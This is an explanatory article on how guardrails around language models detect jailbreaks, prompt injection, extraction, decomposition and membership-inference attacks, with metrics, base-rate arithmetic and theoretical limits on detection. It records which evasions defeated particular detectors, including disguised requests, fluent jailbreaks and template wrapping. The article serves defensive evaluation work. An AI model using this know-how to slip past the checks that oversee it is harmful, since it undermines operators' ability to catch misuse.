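# How guardrails detect adversarial prompts, and whether benign-looking queries can pass as natural traffic

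## What guardrails do and how their detection rate is defined

A guardrail is a filter that sits outside or alongside a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It inspects users' prompts, the model's responses, or both, and can block or flag anything that looks like an attack. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, and guardrails are meant to catch what gets past it. Guardrails are imperfect too, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system then on the market had perfectly robust defenses.

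Guardrails mostly look for adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a system do or reveal something its operator forbids. Some are easy to recognize because they tell the model to ignore its rules or to copy out text it should keep hidden. Others, called benign-looking queries, read like ordinary questions, and their malicious purpose can't be seen from the text of the query alone. Guardrails do worse on these queries than on prompts with obvious marks, but how much worse depends on what counts as detection.

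### The path of one query

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The person could be a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models the company released in July 2026, describes what happens to such a question.

OpenAI scans the messages in every conversation in two steps. A fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, without judging how dangerous it is. If the topic matches, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The two larger models in the family, Sol and Terra, also run with activation classifiers, which check the model's internal computations for signs of harmful content while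 it writes. If they find any, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check confirms or rules out the harm.

OpenAI also sends accounts whose activity passes certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and it may restrict or ban them. It built the safeguards for its later GPT-6 Astra model on this stack.

Other companies intervene at much the same points. Microsoft's Azure cloud service runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a group of classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's response. It stops the model from answering only in a narrow set of cases. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries account by account to find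 behavior that seems harmful only in aggregate. For Claude's computer-use feature, Anthropic acts against users flagged this way only after a review has confirmed a violation.

The evidence available to a guardrail depends on where it intervenes. A prompt filter can stop an attack before the model does any computation, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A response filter can examine the answer itself. A filter on the whole exchange can compare the prompt with the response, and an account-level review can draw on weeks of activity, though often after the model has replied.

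### Blocks and refusals

A guardrail may never have to act on the virus question, because the model may decline to answer it. Such a refusal comes from the model's own training. A user may hardly notice the difference between a refusal and a guardrail's block, but software can distinguish them. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a reply cut off by a classifier ends with a machine-readable refusal code, whereas a reply in which Claude itself declines arrives as ordinary text. Someone who tests a service from outside and reads only the replies can easily mistake the model's refusals for the guardrail's blocks.

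In *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful only if the guardrail let it through and the model then produced harmful content. They therefore reported both the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result, and the share of attempts that the guardrail lets pass.

A low attack success rate is not evidence that a guardrail detects anything, because attacks that get past it can still fail. Wang and colleagues sent 315 harmful requests in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard in front of it. Prompt Guard let every request through, yet only 4.4% of the attempts succeeded, the same rate as with no guardrail. In the other attempts, the model refused or gave an answer that was not harmful enough to count.

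### Six kinds of attack

Attacks on language models differ in what the attacker wants, and also in whether the text has to give the attacker away.

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt meant to make a model drop its restrictions. Many, but not all, jailbreaks have visible signs, such as an elaborate role-play or a string of unreadable characters at the end. Wang and colleagues note that early filters, which measured how improbable a text was, worked only against the unreadable kind. They put jailbreaks whose intent is disguised in a separate category.

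Prompt injection is an attempt to override the instructions a system is following. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user tries to override the operator's instructions, from indirect injection, where the malicious instructions are in third-party content such as a web page. Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering* makes the same distinction based on who the attacker is and where the text enters the system. In an indirect attack, the user's own query is benign, and any sign of the attack would be a command inside a document that should contain only information.

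In a verbatim request, an attacker asks a system outright to repeat hidden text, such as the operator's instructions or documents the system has retrieved. Because the wording of the request reveals the attack, this is one of the easier attacks to write a filter for.

Membership inference targets systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of documents from a database. The attacker tries to work out from the answers whether the database contains a given document. If the database holds a clinic's patient records, the mere fact that someone has a record there can be sensitive. The attacker does not have to ask for any hidden text, so the queries need not look different from a genuine user's.

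Decomposition means splitting a forbidden task into requests that are each permissible and combining the answers. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who do this across sessions, accounts, products and tools. A guardrail that checks one request at a time may classify each one as permissible, which is correct for each request taken alone.

In model extraction, the attacker collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. This is also called distillation when the target is a rival company's model. Here too, each query can be ordinary, and the number of queries and the pattern they form may be the only things that distinguish the attacker from a genuine customer.

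### Choosing what to judge

Evidence of decomposition and extraction attacks is spread across many queries, so a guardrail's designers have to decide what counts as one item. An item can be a single query, a conversation, an account's history, or a traffic window, which is a batch of queries from one or many accounts over a set period. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails similarly, by whether they examine individual words, whole prompts and responses, or entire sessions. Session-level guardrails can in principle catch attacks that unfold gradually, but they need more computation.

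The choice also changes what an error rate means. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of benign queries, and a conversation is flagged if any query in it is flagged. If errors are independent, the same guardrail's false-alarm rate for conversations of 20 benign queries is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser), uses a rule of this kind. It flags an agent's whole session when any step looks wrong. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested it alongside their own detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, and their results on rare attacks appear below.

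### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the unit, there are four possible outcomes. A malicious item may raise an alarm or slip through, and so may a benign one. A table of how often each outcome occurs is a confusion matrix. Take a service that receives one million queries a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a guardrail that catches 90% of the malicious queries while wrongly flagging 1% of the others:

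| | Guardrail flags | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious queries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign queries | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of malicious items that the guardrail flags, here 90 out of 100. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign items that it flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900. Each of these rates uses a single row of the table. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, so it uses the flagged column, and here it is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

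Most guardrails give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so a guardrail's detection rate depends on the threshold chosen.

Operators commonly set the threshold to produce a false-alarm rate they can tolerate, which requires only a collection of benign prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports tests of this method on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. After an update to the underlying model, re-setting the threshold on benign prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine cases in the first phase of the study. But when high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of a reference set of 1,000, the probes caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts at the re-set threshold. Logged traffic is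 therefore a risky reference set if it may already contain attacks.

Researchers show a guardrail's behavior at every threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under the curve (AUC, sometimes AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance.

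The AUC is convenient for ranking detectors, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. For example, two guardrails can both have an AUC of 0.9 but catch very different shares of attacks when the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%. A guardrail that scores 80% of attacks above every benign query, and the rest just like benign queries, catches about 80% of attacks at that rate. One that scores every attack above 90% of benign queries and below the remaining 10% catches none.

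Accuracy, the share of all items that a guardrail classifies correctly, is an even worse summary. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful. The LlamaGuard models correctly passed 97% to 99% of the benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. A guardrail that never flags anything would be 35% accurate on Young's prompts and 99.99% accurate on the million queries in the table above.

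### When attacks are rare

The guardrail in the table catches nine in ten attacks, but it flags about 111 benign queries for every attack it catches because benign queries are far more common. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 attacks would add only ten true alarms and leave the same 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms for the same 90 true ones, which raises precision to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine in every 100,000 benign queries.

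This is the base-rate problem, which computer security researchers encountered long before language models. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on network intrusion detection. Axelsson argued that intrusion detection systems need both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher adds that it is still unclear how low the false-alarm rate must be.

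The general relation is short enough to write out. If p is the share of items that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (p × D) / (p × D + (1 − p) × F).

Neither D nor F depends on how common attacks are, so the ROC curve doesn't either, and a detector with a strong curve can still be nearly useless to the people reading its alerts. Abbasi and colleagues measured this on agents that an attacker had hijacked through indirect prompt injection. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, the same detector at the same threshold would reach a precision of about 0.80 on a test set in which half the items were attacks. Most tests are closer to that mix than to real traffic. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and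 colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate can also affect many people. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates on one set of benign prompts of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. If those rates carried over to a million benign queries a day, the guardrails would raise between about 1,000 and 22,000 false alarms daily, depending on which one was used.

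They might not carry over, because the false-alarm rate depends on which benign queries one tests. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one version of the SelfDefend guardrail flagged 22.1% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, no guardrail in the study flagged more than 8.3%. An operator needs the rate for natural traffic, the queries that genuine users send to that particular service.

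Checking queries twice, as OpenAI does, can lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose a fast first filter flags 1% of benign queries and passes them to a slower model, which flags 5% of those. The combined false-alarm rate is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. However, an attack is detected only if both filters flag it, so the pair can never detect more attacks than the first filter alone.

A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a guardrail that flagged every query would have a detection rate of 100%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in a deliberately difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples, but the table gives no false-alarm rate. The card also reports that Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of benign biology prompts, but that figure covers only the model's own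 refusals, so readers cannot use it to work out how many legitimate biologists the monitor stops.

Benign-looking queries are the extreme case of this problem. Suppose the guardrail gave the 100 malicious queries in the example the same distribution of scores as the genuine ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch about one malicious query. To catch 90, it would have to flag 90% of all queries, including about 900,000 from genuine users. The detection rate would equal the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUC would be 0.5.

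Can a malicious query look so ordinary that no detector could flag it without also flagging genuine users? Evading one detector doesn't settle this, because a better detector may still distinguish the query from natural traffic. A query that looks ordinary alone may also stand out when compared with the previous hundred from the same account.

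## How a guardrail scores a single prompt

Whether a malicious query can pass as an ordinary one depends partly on what the guardrail measures. A guardrail that sees only one prompt can examine its wording, its topic, its apparent purpose, or how improbable the text is. Some guardrails also measure how the prompt affects the model that will answer it. Most of these methods compare a score with a threshold, but they miss different attacks because they measure different things.

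### Fixed patterns

The simplest guardrails compare a prompt with a list of keywords, jailbreak templates shared online, or regular expressions, which describe text patterns such as the word "ignore" followed closely by "instructions". Wang and colleagues note that these rule-based guardrails are fast and make it easy to see why they flagged a prompt, but falter when an attack doesn't fit a known pattern.

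Keyword filters can also match innocent text. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a security company, gives an example from a public test set. A user asks for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment, but ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. The test set labels the prompt a jailbreak, and a keyword filter would flag it, but Datta and Rajasekar consider it benign.

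Pattern matching is still useful for decoding disguised prompts. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a harmful request encoded in it no longer contains any harmful words. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses regular expressions to find and decode such passages before a classifier scores the prompt. In one test, the guardrail caught all 100 encoded prompts, but only 7% with decoding switched off. This preprocessing added less than 0.1 milliseconds per prompt.

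Even here, the designer has to choose the pattern carefully. The rule given by Ahmed and colleagues matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which would include the word "cake". A usable version needs a further condition, such as a minimum length.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples instead of a list. Developers take a small language model that has already been through general training and train it further on prompts labeled malicious or benign. The simplest model in *JavelinGuard*, called Sharanga, works roughly like this:

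1. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The model's layers adjust each token's numbers in light of the other tokens. "Kill" in "kill a computer process" therefore ends up with different numbers from "kill" in "kill a neighbor".
3. The model averages the lists to get one list for the whole prompt.
4. A final layer multiplies that list by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score.

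Many classifiers produce two scores, one for "malicious" (m) and one for "benign" (b), and convert them into a probability with a function called softmax:

P(malicious) = eᵐ / (eᵐ + eᵇ).

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. A guardrail would flag this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

During training, the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if the prompt was malicious, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if it was benign. This procedure doesn't specify which features of a prompt the classifier should respond to, so it can pick up wording, topic, or some accident of how researchers collected the two sets of prompts.

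Datta and Rajasekar wanted to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections without flagging prompts that are merely toxic. When they tested their models on ToxicChat, a collection of 10,165 real user prompts, they counted only the 200 or so with a jailbreak label as malicious. Under these labels, passing an openly harmful request counts as correct if the request has no jailbreak attached.

These models need little computing power. Most of Datta and Rajasekar's models have between 230 million and 640 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took between one and four hours to train on a single graphics processor. The researchers report that models of this kind also run fast on ordinary computer processors.

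### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that takes a prompt and a written policy as input and classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. The policy might list categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is the best-known example.

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails that run on encrypted prompts, describes how Llama Guard classifies a prompt. The guardrail inserts the user's prompt into a template that contains the safety instructions. Like any language model, Llama Guard then gives a score to every token that could come next. It compares only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe", and blocks the prompt if "unsafe" scores higher. It doesn't need to apply softmax, which wouldn't change which score is higher, or to generate an explanation. In effect, this is a two-score classifier with a threshold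 of 0.5, but the scores come from a model with billions of parameters that has processed the safety instructions along with the prompt.

Early judges that had no special training for the task often flagged safe prompts as unsafe. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2 on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that test for exaggerated caution. Llama-2 caught 99% of the unsafe prompts, but its precision was only 0.509, which means about 190 false alarms on the 250 safe prompts. GPT-4 caught 97%, with fewer than 30 false alarms. Both models are now far out of date.

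Newer judges analyze a prompt before deciding whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues describe SelfDefend, which can summarize what the user seems to want and then assess that summary, and GuardReasoner, which writes out a chain of reasoning. The aim is to judge intent as well as topic, and so detect a harmful goal inside a story or role-play. The analysis takes time and computing power. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that judges and cloud moderation services typically add 250 to 900 milliseconds to each request.

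A guardrail can infer intent only from what the prompt contains. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites a finding by Karne (2026) that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit requests being easier for both the model and the guardrail to recognize. If so, a guardrail helps least with requests vague enough for the model to answer, which is where an operator most needs a second check.

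### Embeddings and Reflex-Guard

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An embedding classifier is a small classifier that takes these lists as input. Only the classifier is trained, and the model that produces the lists stays unchanged. This makes it easy to train and quick to run.

Reflex-Guard is a recent example. After the decoding step, an embedding model with 33 million parameters turns the prompt into 384 numbers. It averages the numbers for the individual tokens and rescales the result to a standard length, so that only its direction matters. A classifier then converts this list, x, into a probability of harm. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the formula is

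P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w is a list of learned weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x, and b is a constant. Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25.

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 13,000 benign prompts and 13,000 harmful ones from Anthropic's red-teaming data, then tested them on harmful prompts from other collections. The best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts with a precision of 95.2%. The fastest version took about 38 milliseconds per prompt, nearly all of it for the embedding. But in a full test of 100 prompts, the 99th-percentile delay was at least 285 milliseconds for every classifier, longer than the 255 milliseconds the researchers report for Llama Guard 2.

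Averaging over tokens makes the embedding reflect mainly what a prompt is about. If an attacker adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request, the request still dominates the average, and Reflex-Guard caught all 60 such attacks. But averaging makes detection harder when most of the text is harmless. DrAttack is a jailbreak method that places parts of a harmful request within harmless-looking text, and at the normal threshold Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts.

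Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 benign prompts. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A precision of 95.2% at the normal threshold implies roughly 120 false alarms on the benign test prompts, and lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms. They also say that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch. The paper is good evidence that a topic-based score can miss a disguised request, but it doesn't establish that lowering the threshold would catch such requests without adding false alarms.

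### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, regardless of what the text is about. For a text of t tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₜ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after processing the ones before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens.

If the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is 0.004 to the power of −1/4, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If four tokens of gibberish are then added, each with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity of the whole text rises to about 200, and the perplexity of the last four tokens alone is 10,000.

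In 2023 this looked like a promising defense against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), then a new attack. GCG uses an optimizer to search for a string, usually unreadable, that makes a model comply with a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested two filters, and both stopped nearly every GCG prompt. One scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of ten tokens so that fluent text at the start would not mask a strange string at the end.

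However, Jain and colleagues had set the thresholds just high enough to let through every prompt in AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, so their filters were not designed to catch harmful content. On average, the whole-prompt filter also wrongly stopped about 6% of everyday instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues concluded that perplexity was better used to select prompts for further checks than to block them.

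Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked into the false alarms. Short phrases, computer code, mathematics, misspellings and non-English text could all have high perplexity under GPT-2, the small model they used for scoring. Many of the benign prompts with very high scores were short, whereas GCG prompts are long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in their test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

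Those jailbreaks were in fluent English, so perplexity filtering does not work on them. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, and a malicious question can be as predictable as a genuine one.

Later tests found the same limit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that an attack called BEAST raised a prompt's average perplexity in only 9 of 21 cases, and that perplexity varies too much among ordinary prompts for any single threshold to work well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter for emails that Google's Gemini model retrieves worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against readable attacks.

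Perplexity is still attractive because it takes almost no extra computation if the model already calculates these probabilities. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of the whole prompt. This can help locate a strange passage, but a fluent prompt has no such passage.

### Signals from inside the model

An operator who runs the model can also use several methods to measure what happens inside it when a prompt arrives. These measurements may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model answers the harmful ones.

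**Gradients.** GradSafe (Xie et al., 2024) pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates a gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would make that reply more or less likely. It does the same in advance for two unsafe prompts and two safe ones, and keeps only the groups of parameters for which the unsafe gradients point in similar directions and the safe ones do not. For those groups, GradSafe compares a new prompt's gradient with the unsafe reference using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It flags the prompt if the average similarity exceeds 0.25.

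Xie and colleagues suggest that this works because making a safety-trained model say "Sure" to a harmful request means undoing its safety training, which affects similar parameters whatever the request. They tested this by repeating the XSTest experiment with a version of Llama-2 that had no safety training. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across thresholds, fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Random scores would give about 0.44 on this test set, so most of the advantage over chance was lost. By the same logic, GradSafe should have trouble with any request outside the model's safety training, such as an ordinary question an attacker asks to learn what a database contains. The method also needs access to the model's parameters and an extra backward calculation through the network for each prompt.

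**Concept activations.** *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2025) uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a prompt. It compares the hidden states for harmful and benign prompts and extracts the main direction in which they differ, called the toxic concept. It extracts a jailbreak concept in the same way from the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. JBShield then measures how far a new prompt's hidden state has moved in each of these two directions, and flags the prompt only if both movements exceed their thresholds. Scoring a prompt takes one ordinary pass through the model, and 30 example jailbreaks are enough to calibrate the method.

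JBShield flags a prompt only if it activates both concepts, so it isn't designed to catch a plainly harmful request, which should activate only the toxic one. The model itself has to refuse those requests. An attack with no toxic content, such as a request for hidden instructions, should also pass.

Zhang and colleagues found that JBShield had an average F1 score of 0.94 across nine jailbreak methods, where F1 combines precision and detection rate. They argue that models recognize the harmful meaning inside jailbreaks, and as evidence they translated the concepts back into words. For many attacks, the toxic concept corresponded to words such as "caution" and "warning". For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful request, it corresponded to fragments like "pdata" that aren't obviously related to harm. JBShield still caught nearly all Puzzler prompts after they calibrated it on examples,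 so it may have recognized the attack's form rather than its meaning.

JBShield did much worse when Min and colleagues later retested it with a fixed layer and fixed thresholds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the five models Zhang and colleagues had used. It let through an average of 77% of attacks, though it flagged only one of 1,805 benign prompts.

A **linear probe** applies the logistic regression formula given above to a hidden state instead of an embedding. Developers train it on prompts with known labels, and it can then run while the model processes the user's prompt. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), probe accuracy rose from 76% in the model's early layers to 93% in later ones.

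The main advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the hidden states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts this extra computation at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Probes can also perform well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC above 0.91 on realistic data that differed from the training examples, which is comparable to medium-sized language models acting as monitors. But developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor, and a probe for one kind of danger may miss another.

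Probes can also miss the kinds of harmful requests they were trained on when those requests are presented differently. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes for three models on plain harmful requests and benign prompts. The probes read only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They already flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's safe prompts, and lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have raised that rate.

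In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original harmful request, the probe gave a high score at that point, but the score dropped by the end of the prompt. Flagging a prompt whenever any token scores high doesn't work, because that rule also flagged every safe prompt. A model of how the hidden states change over the course of the prompt caught at least 97% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the safe prompts, although Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished guardrail.

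All of these methods raise the question of whether hidden states contain information about harm that the text alone doesn't. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using reworded or reframed prompts. They distinguish between a signal that the request is harmful and a signal that the model will refuse it. The two usually occur together, but only the first helps a guardrail when a jailbreak has made the model comply.

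Hidden states at the end of the user's request mostly reflected a judgment, but probes reading them did no better than embedding classifiers that used only the text. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that compares hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, did worse than a classifier based on word counts in all 15 models. Hidden states just before the reply were more informative. Monitors reading that position caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But this improvement tracked whether each model was about to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the researchers' automatic count had missed.

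These results suggest that reading a model's internals saves computation but doesn't reveal much about intent that a good text classifier would miss. They don't rule out better methods, but a hidden state is computed from the prompt, so it is the same for two users who send the same words in the same context.

### Attack wording and harmful topics

Apart from improbable text, single-prompt detectors mostly check for wording typical of attacks and for topics that a policy forbids. An attack can have only one of these, or neither.

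| Attack | Improbable text | Attack wording | Harmful topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a GCG string | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Harmful request inside a role-play template | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain harmful request | No | No | Yes |
| Verbatim request for hidden instructions | No | Yes | No |
| Membership-inference question in ordinary language | No | No | No |

Suppose developers train a detector on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, with everyday questions as the benign examples. Either the template or the topic is enough to tell the two groups apart, but templates are long and repetitive, so the detector may learn to rely on them. Nothing in its training penalizes it for ignoring the topic. When someone makes the same harmful request without a template, the feature the detector learned is missing. If the benign examples also include toxic prompts without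 a template, the training teaches the detector to ignore the topic.

A detector trained on harmful topics can miss a request to print a system's hidden instructions, because the request doesn't mention weapons, drugs or violence. The closest examples in the training data may be harmless requests to copy or summarize a text, so the detector may give the request a low score.

An operator can run both detectors and treat a prompt as adversarial if either one flags it. In principle, this covers the first four attacks in the table, but it also combines the detectors' false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of benign prompts can together flag up to 2%.

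It doesn't help with the last row, because a doctor and an attacker might send a clinic's chatbot the same question. Developers could add such questions to the training data, but if genuine users ask the same things, nearly identical prompts would appear under both labels. A detector that sees only the text could then, at best, estimate how often such a question is malicious.

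## What theory says about telling malicious queries from natural traffic

A doctor and an attacker sending a clinic's chatbot the same question is an extreme case. More often, attackers ask slightly different questions from genuine users, or ask the same ones in different proportions, and these small differences can add up over many queries. Several mathematical results show limits on how much a detector can learn from such differences, but each depends on assumptions that real services only partly meet.

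### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Malicious queries are indistinguishable from natural traffic to a particular detector when it gives both similar scores. Another detector may still separate them easily. For example, perplexity filters miss jailbreaks written in fluent English, but a topic classifier can catch many of them.

Malicious queries are **statistically indistinguishable** from genuine ones if no test can tell them apart, however long it runs and however much training data it has. This requires both kinds of query to follow the same probability distribution, or distributions so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

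Malicious queries are **computationally** indistinguishable from natural traffic if no test can separate the two in a feasible amount of time, even though a difference exists. Encryption relies on this. An encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key, but someone with unlimited time could try every key.

### The limit for a single query

Suppose we knew the probability of each possible query from a genuine user and from an attacker. The total variation distance between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of queries. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

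Any guardrail that judges single queries divides them into a set that it flags and a set that it lets through. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the flagged set. By definition, these can't differ by more than the total variation distance, so

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for telling AI-written text from human writing, but the same mathematics applies to any two kinds of text. If the distance is 0.05 and the operator tolerates 1% false alarms, no guardrail can detect more than 6% of malicious queries. On the service described earlier, with 100 malicious queries among a million, a guardrail would catch at most six of them, among about 10,000 alarms.

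A guardrail can't always reach the limit. Suppose 5% of malicious queries contain a template that no genuine user ever sends, and the rest are just like natural traffic. Flagging the template and a random 1% of everything else detects 5.95% of malicious queries at a false-alarm rate of 1%, just under the limit. Now suppose instead that 7% of malicious queries and 2% of genuine ones are about a certain topic, with no other difference. The distance is again 0.05, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% a guardrail can detect at most 3.5% of malicious queries, by flagging half of the queries on that topic.

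The total variation distance (TV) also limits the AUC, which can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. The best possible AUC is about 0.55 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.68 at 0.2. This agrees with *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which states that even the best detector has an AUC below 0.7 when the distance is under 0.2.

This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows the distance for real queries. A working detector gives a minimum: if a guardrail catches 40% of attacks with 1% false alarms, the distance must be at least 0.39. But a guardrail that catches nothing doesn't give a maximum, because a better one may exist. Experiments can therefore disprove a claim that queries are statistically indistinguishable, but failed detectors alone can't prove it. The distance also varies between services, since a question about drug interactions is ordinary on a medical chatbot and unusual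 on a bank's.

### How repeated queries add evidence

A guardrail that evaluates all of an account's queries together can do much better than the limit for single queries. In the example above, 7% of an attacker's queries and 2% of a genuine user's are about a certain topic. If the queries are independent, flagging every account that sends at least seven queries on that topic out of 100 detects 56% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.4% of genuine users. After 400 queries, a threshold of 16 detects more than 99% of attackers and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of genuine users.

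Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance between two batches of independent queries approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. In their analysis, the number of queries needed for a chosen AUC is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single query, so halving δ quadruples the number needed. Detection takes fewer queries if attackers send something that genuine users never send. In the template example, 60 malicious queries have a 95% chance of including the template at least once.

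These calculations assume that the guardrail knows which queries belong together. They also assume that genuine users are all alike. But a teacher who asks about mathematics every day may look far more unusual than the attacker, and more queries from the teacher make a false alarm more likely. An operator therefore has to compare an account with the full range of genuine accounts rather than with the average user.

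### When genuine users also act in groups

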